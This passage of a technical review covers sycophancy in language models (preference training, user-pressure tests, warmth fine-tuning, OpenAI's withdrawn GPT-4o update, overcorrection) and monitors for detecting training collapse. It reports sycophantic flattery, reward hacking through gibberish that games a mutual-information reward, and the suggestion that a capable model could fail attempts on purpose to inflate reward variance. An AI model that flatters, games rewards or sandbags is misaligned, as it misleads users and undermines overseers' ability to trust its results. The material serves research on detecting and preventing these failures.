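The measured effect of pressure also depends on the comparison message, because a control that itself improves the model's behaviour changes what the test measures. Guo and Cui first compared pressure with a message from the same interested person that favoured neither side, and the effect of pressure on Qwen's choices was 0.08. When the comparison message instead encouraged the model to judge by the evidence, the effect was −0.13.

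### How preference training amplifies agreement

A reward model that scores responses without using the prompt cannot reward agreement itself, because the same reply, "yes, you can keep a dog", agrees with a tenant who thinks dogs are allowed and contradicts one who thinks they are banned. Sycophancy needs a reward that depends on the user's stated belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimising such a reward makes a model agree with more false beliefs.

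Take one prompt in which the user states a false belief, and suppose the model agrees with it at rate p before training. At the optimum of the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty of weight β, the rate changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [ p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ ]

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over responses that correct the user, and r is the reward. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

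If m₁ is three times m₀, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 43% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.9% of the time. A model that rarely accepts a false belief to begin with is therefore partly protected.

Whether agreement increases can depend on rare responses. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, so it increases under a strong KL penalty, such as β = 10. Under a weaker penalty, such as β = 1, the rare high-reward corrections outweigh this higher average, and agreement falls.

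The reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses comes from the preferences of the people who compare them. If the reward model fits those preferences perfectly, the average gap equals the average log-odds that people prefer agreement to correction. This average can be negative even when people choose agreement most of the time. Suppose they choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds slightly favour correction.

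To see how common the gap is, the researchers used factual questions to which the user had added a wrong answer or an objection. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when instructed to agree with the user and 64 when instructed to correct them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts, and the correcting responses a higher average score on the rest.

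The researchers sampled several ordinary responses and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it started from.

The effect of the gap is more certain than its size. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different answers, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

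Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. They proved that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test the remedy. It requires a program that can detect both agreement and false beliefs. A penalty on all agreement would be easier to apply, but it would also penalize agreement with users who are right.

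### Pressure when the evidence is in the prompt

A model given good evidence can still give in to user pressure. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 770 claims from United States government climate assessments. For each claim, the model had to choose the confidence level (very high, high, medium or low) that the assessment had assigned to it.

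The researchers combined each of four amounts of evidence with each of four kinds of user message. In one kind the user was neutral, and in the others the user stated a belief, expressed doubt or appealed to experts. Any level the user argued for was at the wrong end of the scale. The table shows accuracy when the user appealed to experts.

| Model | Claim only | With summary of evidence | With research gaps added | With authors' confidence statement added |
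|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Without pressure, Mistral's accuracy on the claim alone was 52.9%, so the appeal to experts lowered it by almost 49 points. Adding evidence restored much of the lost accuracy in Mistral and Qwen. In Gemma and Llama, the summary and the list of research gaps lowered accuracy further, perhaps because an admission of uncertainty supported the user's objection. In the final column, these models were wrong 41% to 53% of the time, even though the authors' statement describes their confidence in standard terms, which should have made the task easy.

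One of the most stable models may have been ignoring the question. The smallest Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, scored 54.2% both when given the claim alone and when the prompt added an appeal to experts. Since 53.9% of the claims had the label "high", a model that always chose "high" would score almost the same. Koneru and colleagues say this model had limited sensitivity to the pressure. Its full distribution of answers would show whether it was also insensitive to the claims.

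At the other extreme, the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 scored 0.0% under the same pressure. A model that always followed the user would also score 0.0%, while guessing would score about 25%.

The test cannot fill all four cells of the two-by-two design because the user was never right and the evidence always supported the same side. It measures how well a model resists mistaken users, so a model that contradicted every user could also score well.

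### What warmth training changes

Training a model towards a constant tone can also change its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on real conversations. They first rewrote the model's replies to be warmer while trying to keep their content. The dataset had only 1,617 conversations, according to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

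The researchers then asked the models factual and medical questions, and questions that tested whether they would repeat common falsehoods or conspiracy theories. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

A false belief widened the gap by only about 4 points compared with plain questions, so most of the loss in accuracy appeared even when there was no opinion to agree with. Warmth training made the models more sycophantic, but it also made them less accurate in general. The study tested no true beliefs, so its results don't show whether the warm models also became more willing to accept a correct suggestion.

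The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the increase in errors. Warm responses were shorter, but warmth still added 7 points to the error rate after the researchers adjusted for length. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

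Ordinary benchmarks missed nearly all of this. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), called the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

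The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. It called this an early assessment and did not report training versions of the model that each left out one change.

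Several checks could have stopped the release:

- The automated tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Expert testers did not flag sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some thought that the model "felt" slightly off.
- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems.

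OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. Such trials partly rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used. If users like to hear that they are right, a sycophantic model will do well in both training and the trial, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy.

A two-by-two test on factual questions might have caught some of the change, but a developer can't look up in a document whether someone should leave their job or confront a relative. To test advice, a developer could vary the facts of the situation and the user's feelings about it. For example, the figures in a business plan might or might not add up, and the user might be excited or doubtful. The model's verdict should depend on the figures, while its tone can reasonably depend on the user's mood.

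OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch.

### When training against sycophancy goes too far

A model can stop giving in to users by never changing its answers. To judge whether it has overcorrected, a developer must decide when an answer should change. Suppose a model is 70% confident in one of two possible answers. If a user who is right 60% of the time prefers the other, the model's confidence should fall to 61% by Bayes' rule, so it should keep its answer. If a reference work that is right 95% of the time supports the other answer instead, the model's confidence should fall to 11%, and it should change its answer. When no document settles the question, the ideal opinion effect is therefore small but not always zero.

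Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured yielding and updating. Yielding is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user suggests a wrong one without support. Updating is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after reading a note with relevant evidence. A model that never changes its answers would score zero on both.

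Four models were trained with DPO, either to resist pressure alone or to resist pressure and use evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A good result is a fall in yielding and a rise in updating.

| Questions | Yielding, resistance training | Updating, resistance training | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (lesser-known facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
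| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| AQuA (mathematical reasoning) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |

On the fact-checking questions, training to resist pressure prevented about as many useful corrections as harmful changes. Before training, Llama answered about 63% of these questions correctly without feedback, so for every 100 questions, yielding fell by roughly 21 answers and updating by roughly 20. On lesser-known facts, the same training improved both behaviours, so it does not always cause overcorrection. The effect also depended on the source of the evidence. On mathematical reasoning, updating fell by 18.3 points when the note appeared as a reference, but by 53.2 points when the user presented the same evidence as their own view.

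Resistance training reduced yielding on every dataset in three of the four models. In nine of these 12 combinations of model and dataset, updating also fell for at least one way of presenting the evidence. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, resistance training increased yielding on every dataset. Joint training helped, but it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations.

More recent commercial models show a similar link between following the user and following a source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user or by an apparently reliable source, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the source 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the source 98% of the time. A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus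 far ahead but would not show how rarely it accepted a credible correction. But half of the suggestions were wrong, so following the source did not always make the answer more accurate.

System prompts that warned the models only about users also made them less likely to follow reliable sources. The researchers then took two open models and set to zero 1,000 weights in each that supported sycophantic answers. The models gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities were nearly intact.

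Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that factual sycophancy comes more from giving a user's claim too much weight as evidence than from seeking approval. Models followed the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. The researchers found no consistent evidence that flattery and excessive validation have the same mechanism as factual sycophancy, which is another reason to test tone and substance separately.

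Telling a model to resist pressure can also make it overcorrect. On 12 of their scenarios, Guo and Cui gave Gemma 3 12B this instruction. Movement in the user's direction fell by 9.0 points on a 100-point probability scale, but total movement rose by 6.7 points because the model sometimes moved away from the user's view. An instruction that also told the model to update on evidence increased its response to evidence under pressure by 23.5 points. The estimates for the other two models were also positive, but too uncertain to show an improvement.

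Some tests of overcorrection don't separate evidence from opinion. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) takes 1,000 questions that a model got wrong and adds the right answer as the user's tentative guess. A model trained with the paper's method accepted the guess 79.6% of the time in the best case. A model that always agreed with the user would accept it every time, so a high rate is reassuring only if the model also rarely accepts wrong guesses.

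An unsupported objection can also lead a model to correct a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers, and finds that the balance between them depends on how much the model may write before it answers. A developer who tests only one-word replies could therefore see a model that had no room to reason and mistake it for a sycophantic one.

Mohsin and colleagues designed a reward to avoid overcorrection. For each question, they wrote two passages that supported opposite conclusions and recorded the model's answer to each without pressure. During training, the model earned reward for staying close to its unpressured answer for the passage it received. A model that repeated one answer regardless of the passage would lose reward on half of the prompts.

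After training, the score for how far pressure shifted Mistral 7B's answers to factual questions fell from 0.049 to 0.032. The separation between its answers to opposite passages rose from 0.29 to 0.38, so the model became both harder to pressure and more responsive to evidence. These improvements may be overstated because the reward and the scores used the same automatic classifier. On a separate benchmark with kinds of pressure absent from training, sycophancy towards a suggested answer fell by up to 17 points.

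## Using the measures as warnings during training

A developer who finds these faults only after training has to repair the finished model or repeat the run. Testing each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in training) could reveal a decline in the model's response to context while the decline is small and ordinary scores still look normal. Such testing helps only if the measures change early enough and rarely raise false alarms.

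### Detection and warning

A monitor can detect nearly every failure without giving advance warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's response token by token for repetitive loops. On Mistral, they raised an alarm in 99% of failing responses, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun. On Llama and Apertus, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. With material from new sources, one of the Llama classifiers still detected nearly every failure but gave advance warning of only 20%. These classifiers monitored single responses, but a measure tracked over a training run can also detect a problem only after it has begun.

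The lead time also has to be long compared with the interval between tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes experiments in which the number of turns an agent took per episode jumped about fifteen training steps before its reward collapsed. A developer who logs turns at every step could act on that warning, but one who tests only every 100 steps has about a 15% chance of running a test within that window.

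A warning should also provide information beyond what developers already measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluations while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known measurement would reveal if somebody used it. Input-insensitivity is usually the second kind, since a few well-chosen pairs of prompts can expose it.

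### The evidence from RAGEN-2

Wang and colleagues call their dependence measure an early warning signal. When they trained an agent without filtering, retrieval accuracy (how often the prompt can be identified from the response) fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. They report no lead time in steps, no alarm threshold and no false-alarm rate. Deciding during a run whether a dip will continue is much harder than seeing afterward which curve fell first.

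In the same run, entropy rose sharply as retrieval accuracy declined, so it may also have given a warning. A developer watching only for falling entropy would have missed this, but an alarm for large changes in either direction might have caught it. The run therefore shows that retrieval can get worse while entropy is high, but it doesn't show that entropy is useless as a warning.

The other main evidence comes from comparing runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and amounts of filtering. The best dependence measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranks. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The 0.39 figure is biased upward because it is the highest from several versions of the measure. Filtering also tends to raise both dependence and success, which could produce much of the correlation.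 The comparison doesn't test whether the measure gives early warning, because a measure that fell at the same time as success could have the same correlation.

A separate set of Sokoban runs, which differed in how they chose prompts for training, gives weaker support. The table shows four of them.

| Prompts kept for training | Peak success | Retrieval accuracy at the peak | Did success ever fall below 1%? |
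|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | Yes |
| Those that make up 90% of total reward variance | 38% | 84% | No |
| Those with at least 20% of the highest reward variance | 45% | 36% | No |
| Chosen by response length | 16% | 91% | Yes |

Peak success and retrieval accuracy were only weakly correlated across the twelve distinct settings in this comparison (rank correlation about −0.15). The run with the highest retrieval accuracy collapsed and had the lowest peak success, while the run with the lowest retrieval accuracy reached the highest peak success without collapsing.

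These runs also allow a rough test of whether either measure separates runs that collapse from those that don't. Success fell below 1% in five runs and stayed above it in seven, which gives 35 pairs of one collapsed run and one stable run. The stable run had higher retrieval accuracy in 19 pairs, barely more than the 17.5 expected by chance, and lower entropy in 25. Twelve runs are too few to show that entropy is the better monitor, but they give no reason to think that retrieval accuracy alone can predict a collapse.

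The run that trained only on the highest- and lowest-reward attempts had a higher success rate than a separate run without filtering (16.8% against 12.9%), but a much lower dependence score (0.20 against 0.83). An alarm for low dependence would have been false if the developer wanted a warning of poor performance, but correct if the developer wanted to know when the agent's reasoning depended little on the puzzle. The measures have much better support for the second purpose, because they estimate dependence on the input. Most of the experiments used models with 3 billion parameters and short tasks such as games and mathematics problems, so the measures' value as forecasts for larger models is uncertain.

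### Cheaper monitors

Training already produces several other signals, including reward variance, which had a correlation of 0.63 with task reward in *RAGEN-2*. Wang and colleagues chose reward variance over dependence for their own stopping rule. They ended a run if the variance stayed below 10% of its early average for five iterations, or if success stayed below 1% for five evaluations.

Reward variance is zero both when an agent always solves a puzzle and when it always fails. Wang and colleagues found more zero-variance prompts as their agents improved. Developers can tell the two cases apart by plotting the average reward next to the variance.

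High variance can mislead too. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Yu Wang (2026) gave agents a small bonus, with a weight of 0.1, for predicting what they would observe next. Success earned 10 points and failure earned none, so when every attempt at a task failed, the bonus supplied most of the variation in reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can turn such a small variation into a full-size update. For the same reason, cutting the weight to 0.01 made no difference. All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and this normalisation collapsed. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Logging the variance of each part of the reward separately would show when a bonus is dominating the updates.

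Response length is easy to record, but a drop in length is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues present shorter reasoning as a sign of template collapse, but reasoning also became shorter on Sokoban with filtering, which preserved dependence better than the alternatives. A length alarm would therefore have gone off in runs that kept their dependence as well as in collapsed ones. Valid formatting is no better as a monitor, since it was nearly perfect in some runs with low dependence.

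### Monitors that use internal representations

Developers can track a trait inside a model using persona vectors, which Lambert describes as directions in the model's activations. A program can find the direction for a trait, such as warmth, from a written description of the trait. A developer can then measure how far each response lies along that direction without retraining the model.

The average position along the vector shows how strong a trait is, but not whether it depends on the context. Suppose a model's warmth is 2 after messages about a bereavement and 0 after questions about a spreadsheet. If training moves both to 1, the average stays at 1 but the difference falls from 2 to 0. A developer looking for input-insensitivity should therefore track the difference between contexts.

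Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the reward model's internal representation to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without producing better responses. Their reward model compresses each response into a vector h, keeping mainly what helps to predict human preferences. They then measure how far h lies from the responses of the supervised model:

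D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the supervised model's vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which adjusts for directions in which ordinary responses already vary widely. If those vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, so a program can calculate how unusual each response is. In the paper's example, the program flags responses with a p-value below 0.01. The monitor tracks the share of responses flagged, so about 1% is normal and 10% would be a clear departure.

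Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses were outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. But the monitor judges each response separately, so it could miss template collapse. If a model gives everyone the same ordinary, sympathetic reply, each copy may look typical of the supervised model. The monitor might also flag a new style that suits the context.

### Lead times and false alarms

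In *The Dark Room*, Yu Wang tested a warning rule on three collapses that had not been used to design it. The rule detected all three, between 13 and 73 steps in advance. It also flagged one of eleven healthy runs, but that alarm may have been justified, because the run scored below its baseline in a later evaluation. The result is promising, but the samples are small. Three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and one false alarm in eleven runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 41%.

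A much larger test, in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It compared monitors on 100 failed training runs and 200 healthy ones. The failures included collapsed rewards and sudden, lasting jumps in the loss. Each monitor received a run's logs at up to four points and could raise one alarm. The researchers set the thresholds to allow about one false alarm for every five healthy runs.

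| Monitor | Failures caught | Training budget saved per failed run | Training budget lost per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike in the loss | 17% | 4% | 12% |
| Rule based on gradient size | 30% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 reading the logs | 29% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol reading the logs | 36% | 7% | 15% |
| Decision trees trained on curve statistics | 41% | 20% | 17% |

The loss-spike rule did no better than chance, since a monitor that fired at random in a fifth of all runs would also catch a fifth of the failures. Even the decision trees missed most failures. If one run in ten fails, the trees would raise about 41 correct alarms and 185 false ones in 1,000 runs, so only 18% of their alarms would be correct.

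An alarm should not stop training automatically, as the last two columns show. With the trees, stopping at every alarm would waste more of the budget than it saved unless at least 46% of runs were going to fail.

A simple threshold on KL divergence caught 51% of the failures, but Zhao and colleagues left it out of their ranking because they had used KL divergence to label 38 of the 100 failures. Tests of dependence measures need the same care, because retrieval accuracy will appear to predict collapse very well if researchers define collapse as low retrieval accuracy.

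These monitors used training logs, such as losses, rewards and gradients, and did not test the model on chosen prompts, so their poor results don't show that behavioural tests would fail. The results are still a reason for developers to want strong evidence that an alarm works, including how it performs on healthy runs, before trusting it.

### A monitoring procedure

A developer can start with a probe set, a fixed set of test prompts kept out of training, and run it at every checkpoint. Each probe can be a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, with the correct result written down in advance.

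| Feature | What differs within the pair | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | The user's father died, or their laptop did | It offers condolences only for the father |
| Use of documents | The hotel's check-out time | It gives the time in each document |
| Stance | The user values security, or ambition | Its advice follows the user's priority |
| Resistance to opinion | The tenant's belief about the lease | Its answer follows the lease both times |
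| Resistance to wording | "Died" or "passed away" | It offers condolences both times |

The scores for these features should stay separate, because a model could become less sensitive to documents and more sensitive to the user's opinion and still have the same average, even though both changes are harmful. The set should also include contexts very different from the training data, because a habit that developers reward in one context can spread to others, as the habit of mentioning goblins did in OpenAI's models.

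Using the score before fine-tuning as the baseline can miss a decline, because some abilities improve before they decline. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, Llama 2's reliance on its context doubled and then fell back to slightly above its starting level, so an alarm based on the starting score would never have fired.

Comparing each checkpoint's score with the highest score so far would catch a decline but raise many false alarms, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Comparing each score with the highest average over several consecutive checkpoints would raise fewer false alarms.

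The tests also take computing time. Running 400 single-prompt probes at 50 checkpoints means generating 20,000 responses, or 40,000 if each probe is a pair. For comparison, the longest runs in *RAGEN-2* generated 51,200 attempts in total, though each attempt could have several turns. To reduce the computing time, developers can run the full probe set only at checkpoints and use less demanding monitors at every step, such as cross-scoring on responses that training has already produced.

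### Setting the alarm

Suppose the starting model passes 90% of 400 probes. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the score, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

An alarm could fire when the score falls more than two standard errors below the baseline, or below 87%. If nothing has changed, the chance of this at any one checkpoint is about 2.3%, so 50 checkpoints would give about one false alarm. A threshold of three standard errors, or 85.5%, would lower the expected number of false alarms over the same 50 checkpoints to about 0.07.

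A stricter rule takes longer to detect a real loss. The table compares how three rules perform when the model's true pass rate suddenly drops to 85%.

| Alarm rule | False alarms in 50 checkpoints | Chance of catching the drop within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One score more than two errors below baseline | 1.1 | 98% |
| One score more than three errors below baseline | 0.07 | 85% |
| Two scores in a row more than two errors below baseline | 0.03 | 76% |

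These figures assume that the probes pass or fail independently. That is doubtful if the 400 probes are 100 situations in four wordings each, because a small change to the model may affect all four wordings together. If the results for the four wordings have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 2.4 points, and the alarm at 87% would fire falsely about five times.

The expected number of false alarms under the first two rules doesn't depend on whether checkpoints are independent, but the chance of at least one false alarm does. With independent checkpoints, that chance is 68% for the two-error rule and 7% for the three-error rule. If successive scores tend to rise and fall together, false alarms will cluster, and waiting for two low scores in a row will give less protection than the table shows.

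The calculation can also overstate the noise. If 360 probes always pass and 40 always fail, the score will be exactly 90% every time. If the developer has earlier runs that turned out to be healthy, the spread of their scores is the best guide to the noise.

The baseline has its own sampling error. If it comes from a single run of the probes, the difference between it and a later score has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the alarm at 87% would give about four false alarms in 50 checkpoints on average. Running the probes ten times on the starting model and averaging the scores removes most of this error.

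Tracking more features also produces more false alarms. With a threshold of three standard errors, tracking five features would produce about 0.34 false alarms per run. Raising the threshold to about 3.5 standard errors for each feature would bring the total back to 0.07.

### Responding to an alarm

*What Broke & Why* recommends saving a checkpoint as soon as a behavioural signal changes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting an alarm at about 1.5 times the baseline number of turns, and it advises developers to respond at once by lowering the learning rate or controlling entropy. Saving a checkpoint takes few resources, so it is worth doing even when the alarm is weak. A false alarm does more harm if it leads developers to change the training.

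A developer could therefore use two thresholds. If a score falls two standard errors below the baseline, they would save the model and rerun the probes with fresh responses. If the rerun confirms the drop, or if a score falls three standard errors below the baseline, they would pause the run and read the responses, since the judge may have labeled them wrongly.

If the loss is real, the remedy depends on its cause. The developer can check whether the reward favours the repeated feature whatever the prompt, whether most prompts have stopped producing differences in reward, and whether the model can answer the training examples without their context. Lowering the learning rate may only delay the problem, because in the formula for the optimal policy, the final rate of a habit depends on the reward gap and the KL penalty, not on the learning rate.

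### When the measure becomes the target

A dependence measure that gives useful warnings could also serve as a training reward. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of this kind in *UpSkill*. They put a strategy number from 1 to 5 before each mathematics question and rewarded both correct answers and mutual information between the number and the response. They wanted each number to produce a different approach, so that at least one of five attempts would succeed.

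Training with both rewards worked for some models. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B solved 86.0% of 500 test problems in at least one of five attempts. The best run with a reward for correctness alone raised this to 89.8%, and the best run with both rewards raised it to 93.0%. For one Qwen model, some of its strategies differed by using Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax rather than different mathematics.

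In other runs, the model produced a different kind of gibberish for each number. The gibberish made the number easy to identify, so it earned a high mutual-information reward even though the answers were wrong. Two Llama runs gave this reward the same weight and differed only in their learning rate. At the end of training, their average mutual-information rewards were almost identical, at 6.33 and 6.35, but their accuracies were 67.3% and 1.0%.

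Shah and colleagues left runs that clearly collapsed out of their main results, so the gains are what the method can achieve when training succeeds. A KL penalty made training more stable. When they trained a smaller model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, on the mutual-information reward alone, its success rate over five attempts fell from 70.4% to 62.0%. With the penalty, the rate was 71.2%.

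*UpSkill* rewards information about a strategy number, not the whole prompt, but a reward based on retrieval accuracy would have the same weakness, because a model could earn it just by restating each question. Filtering prompts by reward variance can also be gamed. Wang and colleagues warn that a capable model could inflate the variance, for instance by failing some attempts on purpose.

A monitor also becomes less informative if training uses the same quantity. Miao and colleagues propose both a monitor based on the distance D and a training penalty on D. The penalty may reduce reward hacking, but it also directly lowers the share of outliers, so a low share is then weaker evidence that the responses are good.

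Choosing the checkpoint with the best probe score is a milder form of the same problem. If all 50 checkpoints have a true pass rate of 90%, the best of them will score about 93% by luck. A second probe set gives a fairer estimate if the developer doesn't use it to adjust the training or choose a checkpoint. If the pass rate stays at 90% on the first set but falls from 90% to 80% on the second, the model has probably adapted to the first set without keeping the behaviour that set was meant to test.
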